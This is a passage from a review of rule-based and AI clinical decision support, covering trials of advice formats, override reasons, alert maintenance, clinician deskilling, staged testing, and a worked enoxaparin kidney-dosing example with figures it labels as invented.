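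Each physician saw one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often decisions would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
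|---|---|---|
| Single recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

The only statistically significant difference between the observed rates was that physicians did better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid. The 9-point advantage of a single recommendation over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and so could its advantage over options to consider (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore does not establish that any form of this advice improved decisions, though physicians who saw a usually suboptimal recommendation did far better than they would have by following it.

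Physicians usually did not follow the model's advice exactly. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. Many also changed poor advice into something better. For example, if the model recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician who gives the fluid and adds one vasopressor is one step away from the advice. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without advice.

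Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They suggest that recommendations that conflicted with physicians' views prompted them to reassess the patient. One participant felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, although five of them were in the single-recommendation group.

Clinicians can correct poor advice by adapting it only when the right answer is close to it. In these cases it often was, since physicians given poor advice were far more likely to make an optimal choice one step from it than further away. Clinicians can similarly adjust an insulin dose that is slightly too high, but when a score wrongly labels a patient as low-risk, there is no intermediate option between sending the patient home and not doing so.

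Even with adaptation, the increase in physicians choosing exactly the recommended treatment was not detectably smaller when the recommendation was poor. A single recommendation may have left physicians more attention for the patient than a list did, but it did not by itself protect them from bad advice.

Showing physicians options to avoid was meant to make them think again, but when a warning was wrong, they chose the treatment it warned against in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. Many fixed-rule alerts similarly warn against a drug without naming another. Twenty-three participants wrote that they would rather see what to do than what not to do. An alert that names a suitable alternative is probably better than a bare warning, which fits the results of the kidney-injury alerts.

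Altinger and colleagues found that a second alternative made physicians more willing to change course. Sivaraman's sepsis experiment appears to conflict with this finding, but it measured the quality of physicians' choices, while Altinger's trial measured only whether they changed course. Listing two alternatives may make sense to get clinicians to reconsider a habit. When the aim is the best choice for a complicated patient, one clear suggestion that the clinician can easily change has slightly better support.

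### Asking for a reason and using it

Designers often require clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice, hoping this will make them follow it. Kwan and colleagues found larger effects in trials of tools that did this, and *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a similar pattern in a review of 162 randomised trials. Both findings come from comparing different tools in different trials. Van de Velde and colleagues looked for trials that compared a tool with and without a required response, and found almost no difference, with a gain in adherence of 0.1 percentage points in the one trial in their main analysis. This evidence is thin, but direct comparisons are the fairer test.

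The better reason to ask clinicians why they overrode a rule is that their answers show where it fails, as they did for Morris's group. A short list of reasons with space for a comment is quicker to fill in than a blank box, and the answers are easier to count. Someone has to read them and decide whether to change the rule, teach the clinicians or leave both alone.

Clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review. About 84% of those overrides appear to be appropriate. Of every 100 warnings, clinicians would thus rightly dismiss about 76 and wrongly dismiss about 14. The review describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which intensive-care units switched to showing only highly relevant warnings. This change reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received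 by 12–14% and shortened stays in intensive care.

Records of clinicians' responses to alerts can mislead, because a clinician may cancel an order and later enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians did this, and it counts a repeat of the same prescription within 48 hours as an override. The Philadelphia warfarin trial used a ten-minute window, which would miss an order re-entered the next morning.

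Override reasons also don't cover wrong advice that clinicians accept, so a reviewer who reads only the overrides will find only the faults that clinicians already catch. The review has to include a random sample of accepted advice and of patients for whom the tool gave no advice.

### Keeping the rule up to date

A rule can start to go wrong when policy changes, even if nobody edits the rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Eight of the 11 had fired at a steady rate, but overrides of one of the other three rose sharply in April. That alert told staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Technical staff found no fault in its logic, but the clinic had stopped requiring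 everyone to wear masks at about that time, and the alert had not been designed for the new policy.

Reviewing the most frequent alerts first is efficient because correcting 11 of them could remove up to half of the overrides. But this approach will miss dangerous errors in alerts that rarely fire. Some frequent alerts are also hard to remove because regulators require the check. A sensible schedule would be to look for changes in firing rates each month and review every rule when a guideline, policy or connected system changes.

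Hospitals seem to do less of this as tools age. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers by how long the hospital had used the tool. At least 45 of the tools were rule-based.

| Time since introduction | What the studies reported |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | Too little training and information; concern about lost efficiency |
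| 7–12 months | Distrust of the data behind the advice; delays and new kinds of error |
| 2–5 years | Clinicians combining advice with their own judgement, and refusing it when the two conflicted |
| Over 5 years | Ways of working around the tool's limits |

No study that followed a tool beyond two years reported on user feedback or system monitoring. Hospitals may still have been doing both, but they should plan for this work before the project team disbands.

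Newton and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that clinicians learn a tool's limits with experience, which would count against the fear that they gradually stop checking. The evidence for this is weak. The studies covered different tools and different clinicians, only six dated from the two-to-five-year period, and most relied on clinicians' own reports, which can include times they refused advice but not errors they failed to notice. None of the studies looked at how new staff take up a tool already in place, though new staff may be the most likely to rely on it because they have never worked without it.

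### Loss of skill

A tool can also weaken the skill clinicians need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% to about 22%. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall.

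That AI helps doctors notice something on a moving image, which a points score doesn't do. A doctor who stops adding up a HEART score by hand loses little skill. But a nurse who has always accepted a tool's insulin instructions may be unable to choose a dose when the software fails or abstains, leaving the nurse without advice for the patients who need the most judgement.

Cabitza and colleagues rate the risk of lost skill as highest when the tool decides alone, but they base this on reasoning, not measurement. In the QCancer experiment, GPs gave their own estimate before seeing the formula's, and their small improvement suggests that tools can be designed to build skill instead. Asking for a first answer in every case would be slow, and the ECG results suggest that it can reduce accuracy. A hospital could ask for one in a small random share of cases, or hold regular practice sessions without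 the tool. Either would also let it track clinicians' unaided skill over time.

### Testing before and after release

The test that needs the fewest resources uses invented patients. Gárate and colleagues propose a fixed set of cases, each written to trigger one part of the rules, with the expected output decided in advance. The designers rerun the whole set after every change. Because a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same case, any new result must come from the change. This test can show that the software follows the written rule, but not that the rule is right.

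Next, the tool can run on real patients' data without displaying its advice. The hospital learns how often the tool would give advice, how often data are missing and how often clinicians already do what it recommends. Experts can review a sample of the advice before it can harm anyone.

A silent run, in which clinicians do not see the tool's advice, cannot show how they respond when that advice is wrong. Researchers can test this with simulated cases that contain planted errors, since deliberately giving wrong advice in real care would be unethical. The errors should be rare, so that clinicians do not come to expect them, and should include both missed dangers and false warnings. Researchers should report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

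The trial in real care should then randomise who sees the advice. Van de Velde and colleagues judged 43 of the 66 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, often because clinicians in the comparison group were exposed to the tool being tested. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out a stepped-wedge design for the trial of selected intensive-care warnings. The trial is a useful model because it tested a change to existing alerts, and a hospital can do the same whenever it revises a rule.

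Plans for a rule-based tool need to include patients' outcomes from the start, because higher adherence may mean that more patients got suitable care or that more clinicians followed a rule that did not suit the patient. Van de Velde and colleagues found that the design features which improved adherence made little or no difference to patients' health.

### A worked example: dosing for weak kidneys

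The kidneys clear enoxaparin, an injected drug for blood clots, so a normal dose can build up and cause bleeding in patients whose kidneys work badly. Alerts that check drug orders against laboratory results can help. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of such alerts, in which the share of drugs that were dosed wrongly or should have been avoided was 33% with the alerts and 49% without.

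Suppose that a hospital wants a rule for enoxaparin. Doctors commonly give 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours to treat a clot, and the same amount once a day if the kidneys clear less than 30 millilitres of creatinine-containing blood a minute. A standard formula estimates this clearance:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

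For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5, the estimated clearance is 60 × 60 ÷ 108 × 0.85, or 28.3, and the recommended dose under the rule is 60 mg once a day. With a creatinine of 1.4, the clearance would be 30.4 and the recommended dose would be 60 mg twice a day. This small difference in a blood test doubles the daily dose, which is a good reason to display the clearance and the cut-off with the advice.

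The advice appears when the doctor selects the drug. It gives one dose together with the age, weight and creatinine it is based on, so the doctor can spot a wrong weight without opening another screen. If the patient is on dialysis or has no recent weight or creatinine result, the rule shows a message instead of a dose. The doctor can change the dose after choosing a reason from a short list.

The hospital runs the rule silently for three months, then switches it on. Two pharmacists, unaware of what the doctor did, judge each recommendation to lower a dose. All figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

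| Invented figures | Silent run | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to lower the dose | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Doctor's dose matched right advice | 110 of 180 (61%) | 162 of 180 (90%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Doctor's dose matched wrong advice | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Overall match | 57% | 85% | 88% |

The overall figure improves in every period, but the whole increase between the two live periods comes from doctors following wrong advice more often, which a hospital tracking only that figure would miss. The doctors may have stopped checking, but with only 20 wrong recommendations in each period, the rise from 8 followed to 14 could also be chance. The hospital would need about 40 wrong recommendations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a real change of that size, so it also tests its doctors on simulated cases with planted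 errors.

The override reasons point to a fault in the rule. Most of the doctors who refused wrong advice had chosen "kidney function changing" as their reason. Blood creatinine lags behind changes in kidney function, so a patient recovering from kidney injury can have much better clearance than the formula estimates. Of the 20 wrong recommendations in months 4–6, 14 were for patients like this. The pharmacists also check 100 random patients whose dose the rule left unchanged. Three needed a lower dose, and all three had rising creatinine, which makes the formula overestimate clearance.

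The designers could make the rule give no recommendation when creatinine has changed by 0.3 mg/dL or more within 48 hours. That would remove the 14 wrong recommendations to lower a dose, but also 10 right ones. In months 4–6, doctors followed nine of the 10 right recommendations and refused four of the 14 wrong ones, so 13 of these 24 patients got the right dose. In the silent run, when doctors saw no advice, 18 of 24 similar patients did. Withholding advice in these cases should therefore give about five more patients the right dose every three months. The designers also add a patient with falling creatinine to their fixed test cases.

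To judge whether the rule is worth having, the hospital again has to separate right advice from wrong, so that it can put its own figures into the break-even formula. It also has to count bleeds and new clots, because too low a dose can let clots form. Compared with the silent run, 52 more patients in each live period got the lower dose they needed. If the higher dose would have caused a serious bleed in one in 20 of them, the rule prevents two or three bleeds every three months. A single hospital could not distinguish that from chance, so the trial would need many hospitals using the same version of the rule.
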